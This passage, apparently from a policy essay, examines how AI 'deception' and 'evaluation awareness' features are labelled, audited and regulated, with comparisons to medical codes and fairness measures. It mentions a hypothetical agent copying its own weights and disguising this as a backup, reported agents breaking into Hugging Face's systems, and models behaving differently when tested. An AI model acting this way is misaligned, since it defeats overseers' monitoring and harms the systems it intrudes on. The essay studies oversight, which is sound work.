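| Decision | Suppressing features in Opus 4.6 | Monitoring Mythos Preview | Could an outsider check it? |
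|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vocabulary | "Evaluation awareness" | Several concepts, including deception and distress | Partly, because the names are public and anyone can dispute them |
| Map family | Features in the activations | Sparse autoencoder features | Only with access to the activations |
| What counts as a good fit | Correlation with evaluation awareness | The pipeline's match between features and concepts | Only with the activations and the examples behind each label |
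| Inputs covered | Anthropic's automated audits | Samples of training transcripts | Only with access to the conversations and transcripts |

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so other researchers can't compute the features. A customer can test how Opus 4.6 responds to harmful requests, but cannot suppress a feature and repeat the experiment. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an explanation that undermines the more alarming reading of its own result, but readers have to rely on Anthropic to choose between the two interpretations.

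### What the new audit laws require

Governments have begun to require or encourage outside audits, which could in principle settle what evidence of deception a developer needs. Illinois went furthest. In July 2026, it became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

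The auditor has to establish whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. Each developer writes and publishes its own framework, which describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and identifies serious incidents. The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", which are company procedures, such as rules on who can stop a release, and are unrelated to a network's internal states.

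The Act comes closest to naming an internal concept in its definition of a critical safety incident. One kind of incident is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The incident must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, but the Act does not define "deceptive techniques".

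Suppose an agent copies its own weights to an outside server and records the file in its activity log as a routine backup. If the agent represented the file as its weights and chose the description to avoid attention, most people would call this deceptive. If it had misidentified the file, the log entry would be a mistake. The activity log looks the same either way, so the developer has to decide what evidence would distinguish the two. A developer with a narrow concept of deception would report fewer incidents. The auditor would mainly check whether it had followed its own procedure for identifying them, because the reporting duty is in a different section of the Act from the one the audit covers. (Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.)

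The Act's definition of catastrophic risk raises the question less directly. It counts some risks as catastrophic if a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be a crime such as theft by false pretence "if the conduct had been committed by a human". People normally commit that crime only if they know that what they are saying is false. The Act does not specify whether a court should look for a counterpart of that knowledge in the model, or ignore the model's states and imagine a person with the usual criminal intent doing the same thing.

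The Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported finding no deception because it sincerely relied on a badly labelled "deception" feature might therefore be within the law. The Act sets no standard for such evidence, so whether that reliance was reasonable would depend partly on what other developers and auditors do.

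California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law to register from 2029. These audits also concern internal controls, processes or systems. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and none exist for reading beliefs or intentions from activations.

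Some of AB 1405's requirements could still help ground maps. An auditor must file a description of the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. An auditor that used a deception probe and claimed it was valid would therefore have to explain why, although it could redact trade secrets. An auditor's reports must also describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, so a company that built a developer's deception monitor could not later audit that monitor.

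The other Californian law, SB 813, creates approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By 2028, a state agency must set out how organisations can apply. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency then judges whether the applicant is competent to assess risks and identify suitable metrics. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

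Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given public bodies a larger role. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises one version in which a state commission would have developed standards for assessing AI systems. The commission could have decided what auditors should count as evidence of deception, though the summary does not show that it would have. An older version would have created a legal presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model. Under the law as passed, a court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case. That seems sensible while auditors still choose their own methods.

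The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If developers of the most capable models sign it, they agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model, which the code links to deception, among other causes. In most cases, they must also bring in independent external evaluators. The code leaves the developers and evaluators to decide how to detect deception.

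None of these rules defines belief, intention or deception as a state of a network or prescribes a method for reading such a state. Legislators had good reasons to leave this open, because methods change quickly and a law that required a particular kind of probe in 2026 might force auditors to use a discredited method in 2028. But somebody has to define the concepts, and at present the developer does so when it writes its framework and labels its features. Auditors can use their own definitions if they have enough access.

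Safety researchers distinguish between validation, which checks whether a specification captures what people want from a system, and verification, which checks whether the system meets that specification. An audit under the Illinois law checks whether a company followed its own procedures, which is further removed from the model than either. If a procedure required staff to review every transcript in which a certain feature exceeded a threshold, the auditor could confirm that they had done so without learning whether the feature tracked deception.

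### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have gone beyond the laws by letting some outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues for this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise while the developer is using it internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which makes behaviour in tests less informative and internal evidence more valuable.

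Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were beginning to work with roughly the access its own employees have. The company said it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. This would help a great deal if the main problem were secrecy. But if Anthropic had misunderstood a feature inside one of its models, an evaluator who learned everything Anthropic knew would share the misunderstanding.

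Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

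Two of these exclusions affect what METR could do with internal evidence. Without customer data, it could not check for itself whether the "evaluation awareness" features are active during real attempts at misuse. It could ask Anthropic to run the comparison and report the totals, but it would have to trust the result. Withholding the architecture may matter less, because an evaluator could use a tool that shows which labelled features are active without knowing how the network is built. But to train a new probe or autoencoder, the evaluator would need to choose layers and know something about what they contain, so this restriction could push evaluators towards the maps Anthropic has already made.

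Most evaluators have less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at that level, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

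OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. The choice of Goodfire suggests that OpenAI expects at least some of the work to involve model internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

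These commitments do more than the laws to make an independent map possible, because they could give outsiders access to the evidence they would need, but they do not oblige anyone to make one. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes to investigate incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. An investigator could do all of this without reading the model's activations. For many incidents, that may well be the better use of their time, since training records can show why a model learned to do something even when its features are hard to interpret.

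### Causal evidence and borrowed labels

Some researchers think that governance should rely much more on interpretability. AI companies face private oversight as well as public regulation. For example, insurers decide whether to cover a system and hospitals decide whether to buy one, and both need to know whether it will keep behaving well in untested conditions. Santos-Grueiro argued that behavioural tests may not settle this. Researchers who favour interpretability think that interchange interventions and similar methods can supply the missing causal evidence. They therefore think developers should design models that auditors can inspect, and give each kind of overseer as much detail as its role requires.

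The best part of this argument is that other people can repeat an intervention. If Anthropic reports that suppressing a set of features increased cooperation with misuse, METR could suppress the same features and see whether it gets the same increase. Such a result is much easier to verify than a researcher's impression that a model seems honest. Interventions also give an auditor a reason to reject features that have no effect on behaviour, however convincing their names.

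An audit of this kind uses the developer's labels. METR could reproduce the Opus 4.6 result exactly, and certify it, without learning whether the features represent "this is a test" or "this request looks suspicious". Causal evidence shows that the features affect the model's behavior, but it shows what they represent only if the auditor also tests rival labels that predict different effects. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a match under interventions can mean very little unless someone has justified a restriction on the map.

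Financial auditors have a similar relationship with the companies they audit, but they rely on accounting standards that define terms such as "revenue". If a company counts loans as revenue, its auditor can cite the rule it broke. An auditor who thinks an AI developer has defined "deception" too narrowly has no such rule to cite, and can only argue that another definition would be better.

An auditor with access to activations could avoid relying on some of the developer's labels. To check "evaluation awareness", the auditor could write its own conversations, some resembling tests and others ordinary use, with harmful and harmless requests in both groups. The developer would run the model on them without knowing which was which. If the features responded to harmful requests in both groups but not to harmless tests, "evaluation awareness" would be the wrong name. The auditor could also train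 its own autoencoder, but two autoencoders trained on the same activations often find different features, so a mismatch would not prove the developer wrong.

Auditors may also depend on a developer's models to interpret the evidence. When METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the model METR used came from the same family as those in the attack. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, so METR could hardly have reviewed them without some automated help. But if models in the same family share a blind spot about what counts as deceptive, an investigator who relies on one to find suspicious messages may miss the same cases. Having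 another developer's model read a sample of the messages would be an inexpensive way to check for this.

Where an auditor cannot run such checks, it can at least disclose what it took on trust. This disclosure would fit under California's requirement to describe gaps in evidence and access. An audit report could state, for instance, that the developer assigned the label "deception" to a feature, that the auditor confirmed the feature's effect on behaviour, and that it did not test any other label. An insurer or a regulator could then decide how much weight to give the finding.

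## Concepts fixed by institutions: medical codes, fairness measures and public input

Institutions outside accounting have also defined terms that people could reasonably define in other ways. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a classification of diseases that hospitals use to record diagnoses and bill insurers. US regulators have defined when a hiring test looks discriminatory. A developer who adopts a definition like these doesn't have to write one, but inherits any flaws it has.

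### Comparing a model with a published hierarchy

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a model's behaviour with a hierarchy of concepts that people have agreed on, in which specific concepts such as "maple" come under general ones such as "tree". They assume that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar, so a model that has learned human categories should mistake an apple for another fruit more often than for a motorcycle.

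The method takes the model's probability for each possible answer and adds these up through the hierarchy. If an image classifier gives maple 0.6, oak 0.2 and pine 0.2, then "tree" gets 1. Abstraction match is the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls from one level to the next, measured as entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where v is each probability at that level. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1.37 bits for the three species and 0 for "tree", so the match is 1.37. If the classifier split the same probabilities between an elephant, a mushroom and a chair, the entropy would still be 1.37 at the next level and the match would be 0.

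Boggust and colleagues applied this to a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images whose 100 classes come in 20 groups. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. In nearly half of its decisions, it settled on one class or at least one group, but these decisions included only 18% of its mistakes. Most mistakes were therefore not confusions between similar classes, such as two kinds of tree. The classifier still seemed to have learned some categories. On images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, replacing those five classes with the group "people" removed 74% of its uncertainty.

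The hierarchy caused some of the mismatches. CIFAR-100 has exactly five classes in every group, which splits vehicles into two groups with no clear difference between them. It also puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. This is biologically correct, but the difference is hard to see in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose the classifier gives shark 0.6, whale 0.2 and dolphin 0.2. Under the biological grouping, the entropy falls from 1.37 to 0.97, for a match of 0.40. If the hierarchy had a group for large ocean animals instead, the same output would give a match of 1.37. Boggust and colleagues suggest that someone who needs biological categories should find better training images, while someone who cares only about appearance could change the hierarchy.

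They also tested five older language models, using WordNet, a database of English words, as the hierarchy. An existing test compared one specific answer with one general answer, such as "Alberta" and "Canada", and found only a slight preference for specific answers. When the researchers counted all the more specific and more general answers, the model BERT-large preferred a specific one more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. But on questions about people's occupations, it ranked a correct answer of any kind above all the wrong ones only about 1% of the time.

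The method uses a model's outputs as a stand-in for its internal states, so it doesn't produce a grounding map. It also reveals little when a model is confident and correct, because there is no uncertainty to analyse. Boggust and colleagues suggest that later versions could compare the hierarchy with internal representations directly.

### The official definition and the coders' habits

Their medical case study used ICD-9, the ninth revision of the WHO's classification of diseases, which arranges 21,116 concepts in seven levels. Acute frontal sinusitis, for example, comes under acute respiratory infections. Two professional medical coders and two managers from health organisations compared this hierarchy with MIMIC-III, a dataset of hospital notes that many researchers use to train automated coding systems. They examined the codes that people, not a model, had assigned to 3,372 sets of notes.

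The experts found too many codes for "other" and "unspecified" conditions. Coders are supposed to ask the doctor for details, and one expert pointed out that insurers are more likely to pay a claim when the code is specific. A model could therefore match the dataset's labels perfectly and still depart from the WHO's standard. Such departures can result from coders' inexperience or from deliberate misuse of codes to get larger payments. The dataset also had few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, which worried the managers because a model trained on this large hospital's records might do badly in a maternity clinic.

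A developer who trains a model on these labels adopts the hospital's practice instead of the official definition, perhaps without noticing. But the official definition had faults too. The WHO made the codes more specific in the next revision, which suggests that ICD-9 caused some of the overuse of "unspecified".

Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that a shared hierarchy doesn't capture how individual doctors think and favours knowledge that is easy to formalise. Their interviews with seven experts across the language and medical studies show that experts could use the method to find real problems. They did not compare it with other methods, so the interviews don't show whether it finds more problems than an ordinary audit would.

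### Two meanings of a fair risk score

The WHO's classification provides one official answer, but "fair" has several reasonable definitions, and mathematicians have proved that a risk score usually can't meet all of them.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labeled high-risk, and that white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been labeled low-risk. Other analysts replied that a given score corresponded to about the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

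*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why both sides could be right. Calibration requires, for example, that about 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend in each group. Balance requires that people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who do. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who reoffend). A score can meet them approximately only if the data is close to one of those two cases.

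An invented example with 100 people in each group shows the conflict. In both groups, 80% of people labeled high-risk and 20% of people labeled low-risk reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 50 people, 40 reoffend | 20 people, 16 reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 50 people, 10 reoffend | 80 people, 16 reoffend |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
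| Reoffenders with a low-risk label | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The label means the same thing in both groups, but a person in group A who doesn't reoffend is more than three times as likely to get the high-risk label. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that unequal errors like those ProPublica found follow directly from using a tool without predictive bias on groups with different base rates. For yes-or-no labels, the reason is an identity. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, FPR the share of non-reoffenders with that label, and FNR the share of reoffenders without it. Then:

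FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates can't both be equal, except in extreme cases such as a tool that raises no false alarms. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a longer version of the paper, confirms that COMPAS is roughly calibrated and that its error rates differ between groups.

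Suppose a second tool had error rates of 20% in both groups. In group B, it would wrongly label about 14 people high-risk instead of 4, and miss about 6 reoffenders instead of 16. People with the label would now have an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 65% chance in group B. If courts sentence people with the label to longer terms, about ten more people in group B who would not have reoffended would serve longer terms, while the potential victims of the ten extra reoffenders the tool identified might benefit.

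Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one definition over another. The invented network with two candidate beliefs was a hard case partly because nobody could observe what it believed. Here the table contains every outcome, so collecting more data would not resolve the disagreement.

### Measurement as governance

The base rates in this dispute depend on how researchers define reoffending. Studies of COMPAS count someone as a reoffender if the police arrest them again. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, they will arrest people there more often for the same conduct. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests but still be misleading about crime.

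Abigail Jacobs calls such choices measurement as governance. Whoever decides how to measure a social concept also decides which people belong in which category and which systems count as fair, usually out of public view. Jacobs recommends using psychologists' tests of validity to bring these decisions into the open. These tests include whether a measure covers the whole concept and whether it relates to other measures as it should. They also apply to a developer's "deception" feature, because it also measures a disputed concept. If the feature detects fabricated test results but not misleading omissions, for example, it covers only part of what many people mean by deception.

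Regulators can end a dispute about measurement by picking a number. In August 1978, four US agencies published joint guidelines on hiring tests in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Their four-fifths rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), compares the rates at which people of each race, sex or ethnic group pass a test. A rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass, the ratio is 0.75 and the test falls short, but it would meet the threshold if 48% of women passed.

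There is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.75 or 0.85. The result also depends on comparing pass rates rather than failure rates. If 95% of one group and 90% of another pass, the ratio is about 0.95, although the second group fails twice as often. The rule's main advantage is that employers know it in advance and anyone with the figures can check it. An employer whose test falls below the threshold can still show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, so in effect the threshold determines who has to justify a test.

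An agency can withdraw a fairness measure it has adopted. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC sent a rule for White House review in October 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of its guidelines, probably including the four-fifths rule. The federal statute under which people can challenge tests with unequal effects remains in force, some states are strengthening their own protections, and some vendors of AI hiring tools use the four-fifths rule in their audits. In June, the Justice Department had argued in a legal opinion that the guidelines conflict with the statute. According to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), the department treats unequal outcomes in that opinion mainly as a way to identify intentional discrimination. On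 that view, a ratio of 0.75 would be evidence of intentional discrimination rather than of an unlawful unequal effect.

A regulator could set a similar threshold for AI systems, such as the share of deceptive messages a monitor must catch. But the four-fifths rule is easier to apply, because people can count how many applicants pass a test without first agreeing on what discrimination is. To apply a rule about deception, they would first have to agree on a set of deceptive messages.

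### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also ask the public what rules a chatbot should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI with about 1,000 people chosen to be broadly representative of US adults. The participants proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The voting platform, Polis, groups people by how they vote, and it found two groups. The organisers looked for statements that both groups supported, merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for training.

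About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

Collective Constitutional AI let participants state principles, which gave the public more say than is usual in alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values, and many relied on people's preferences between possible answers, which gave people no way to state a principle.

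But they chose only the wording of the principles. In this kind of training, a language model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the final model learns from these choices. If a principle prohibits harmful advice, what counts as harmful depends on how the language model applies the word. Smart and colleagues warn that replacing human annotators with models could leave people with fewer ways to contest such judgements.

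The organisers might also misread what the voters meant. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe Alice, who would rather get her coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food. In a simulation of similar cases, a program that inferred only a person's preferences inferred the wrong ones with high confidence, while a program that also inferred how the person understood the layout got the preferences right. Similarly, voters who approve "the AI should not deceive people" may be thinking only of outright lies, or may also want to prohibit misleading omissions.

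Public input could inform a grounding map more directly if the organisers asked about disputed cases, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for safety specifications. They might collect transcripts on which two deception monitors disagree and ask participants which they would want flagged. The answers would show what participants mean by "deception" and where they disagree with each other.

Because people disagree about values, some researchers propose that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. For example, the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI had to decide which country to consult and how much support a statement needed from each group. The objection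 is correct, but it may be less serious than it sounds, because people who disagree about policy often accept the same rules for elections.

### The argument from inductive risk

These cases suggest a general argument for treating the choice of a grounding map as a matter of governance:

1. Several maps fit all the available evidence.
2. They give different answers in some cases that nobody has been able to check.
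3. Their mistakes in those cases would fall on different people.
4. Choosing between the maps therefore involves weighing some people's losses against other people's.
5. That decision needs someone with legitimate authority to make it, such as a legislature, a regulator or a body that represents the people affected.

The argument draws on philosophical work about inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements because the amount of evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas later applied Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists disagreed about how to classify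 growths on the same slides of rat liver. Counting borderline growths as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as harmless could endanger people's health. An annotator who labels borderline transcripts as deceptive or honest faces the same kind of choice.

Suppose two deception monitors agree on every labelled transcript, but only one of them flags a certain kind of omission. The evidence suggests a 20% chance that such an omission is deceptive. Flagging it is then worthwhile only if missing a deception is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 times the harm of a miss must exceed 0.8 times the harm of a false alarm. A patient who relies on the model for medical advice might consider a miss ten times as bad. The developer loses customers when its monitor blocks good answers and suffers little of the harm from deception, so it might consider a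 miss only twice as bad. Given the same evidence, the patient would choose the monitor that flags the omission and the developer would choose the other one.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A developer could similarly publish both monitors' results along with the 20% figure. This would be an improvement because other people could then see the choice and weigh the possible errors for themselves. But somebody still has to set the threshold for the monitor in use, just as somebody has to choose α for Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. The 20% figure may itself depend on how annotators classified borderline cases.

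The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a value judgement requires outside authority. Doctors and engineers weigh risks every day without a vote, though they usually work within rules that other people set, and patients can often refuse a treatment or sue. If two maps differ only in which neurons hold a variable, researchers can choose between them without consulting anyone. The case for outside authority is stronger when potential harm is serious and the people at risk can't easily avoid it.

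### What a public decision cannot do

Defining a word doesn't add information to a network's states. If a driving model has merged pedestrians and red lights into one output, people can't use that output to distinguish the two, even if they vote on the definitions. If a legislature defined deception by intention, and researchers found no state that tracked intention in a particular network, the researchers would have to report that they could not support the guarantee. An institution that chooses a definition therefore also needs a test that a proposed map can fail.

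Evidence can also remove the need for a decision. In the driving example, adding the ambulance task ruled out every map that was wrong about pedestrians, so there was no dispute about them left to settle. When another experiment would take little time or money, researchers should run it before asking the public to choose. Otherwise, they could use "this is a value judgement" as an excuse for not doing the experiment.

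Institutions can also keep a bad definition in use. Researchers still use CIFAR-100's two groups of vehicles because the groups came with the dataset. Public bodies may adopt a developer's definition without examining it. Smart and colleagues write that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed they were aligned with human values, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

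Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that specifying values becomes dangerous when the specification stops changing in response to the systems it governs. For example, developers might train a model to be "transparent", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The model might then become able to write clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. It would be transparent in one sense but not in another, a distinction the original definition didn't make because nobody had needed it.

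The WHO's revision of its disease codes is an encouraging example of an institution correcting a definition. The four-fifths rule is less encouraging, because officials are withdrawing it over the kind of liability it supports, not because they have found a better threshold. Großmann adds the useful constraint that we should judge a system's alignment by a target fixed in advance, because after a bad outcome it is easy to say that nobody intended it. An institution that revises its definition of deception could follow this rule by applying the new definition only to models released after the change.

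### Whether alignment divides into a technical and a normative part

Researchers often separate the normative problem of deciding which values an AI system should follow from the technical problem of making it follow them. Under this division, choosing a grounding map seems purely technical. The public would say that models must not deceive, and engineers would find the internal states that amount to deception.

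One of Großmann's examples shows why the division is hard to maintain. In 2016, researchers edited a set of word vectors to remove gender stereotypes. They removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Mathematically, they could have removed either, so they had to judge which association was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning. They made that judgement while doing the engineering.

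LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, criticises the division more generally, arguing that saying alignment has a normative part does not help anyone decide which values to choose or why. LaCroix treats alignment as a relation between people who delegate a task and the system that carries it out, and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. Misalignment can come from objectives that don't capture what people want, people's lack of information about the system, or conflicts between the people it affects. Reducing one of these does not necessarily reduce the others. A deception monitor could have all three problems. Its label might cover only part of deception, its users might be unable to inspect it, and those users might weigh misses and false alarms differently from the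 developer. Giving an outside evaluator full access would help fill the gap in information, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the users and the developer.

LaCroix is right that developers can't hand the normative part to one team and the technical part to another, but some questions, such as whether suppressing a feature changes a model's output, have answers that don't depend on anyone's values. LaCroix presents the framework as a complement to technical work. It helps people locate a conflict, but they still have to resolve it.

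Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that meaning lies in human practice and not in the model. The argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from how people use them together, and Robert Brandom, who described asserting something as taking on a commitment that others can challenge. A language model produces sentences, but people decide whether those sentences are correct and bear responsibility for relying on them. On this view, whether a system has beliefs or commitments depends on its standing among people who hold each other to account, so it can't be determined from the network alone. Aligning AI then means building constraints into human institutions rather than giving a machine the right goals.

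This view fits the medical codes well. "Unspecified anaemia" means what it does because of how doctors, coders and insurers use it. If Fenoglio is right, it is a mistake to look for the state that really is a model's belief. But institutions still need evidence about what a model will do, and internal states can provide it. Fenoglio accepts that a model's reports about itself can depend causally on its internal states, but denies that this makes the reports commitments. An institution could therefore assign the word "belief" to a state for a particular purpose and require developers to show that the state serves that purpose. It would still need a reason to assign the word to u or to v in the invented network.
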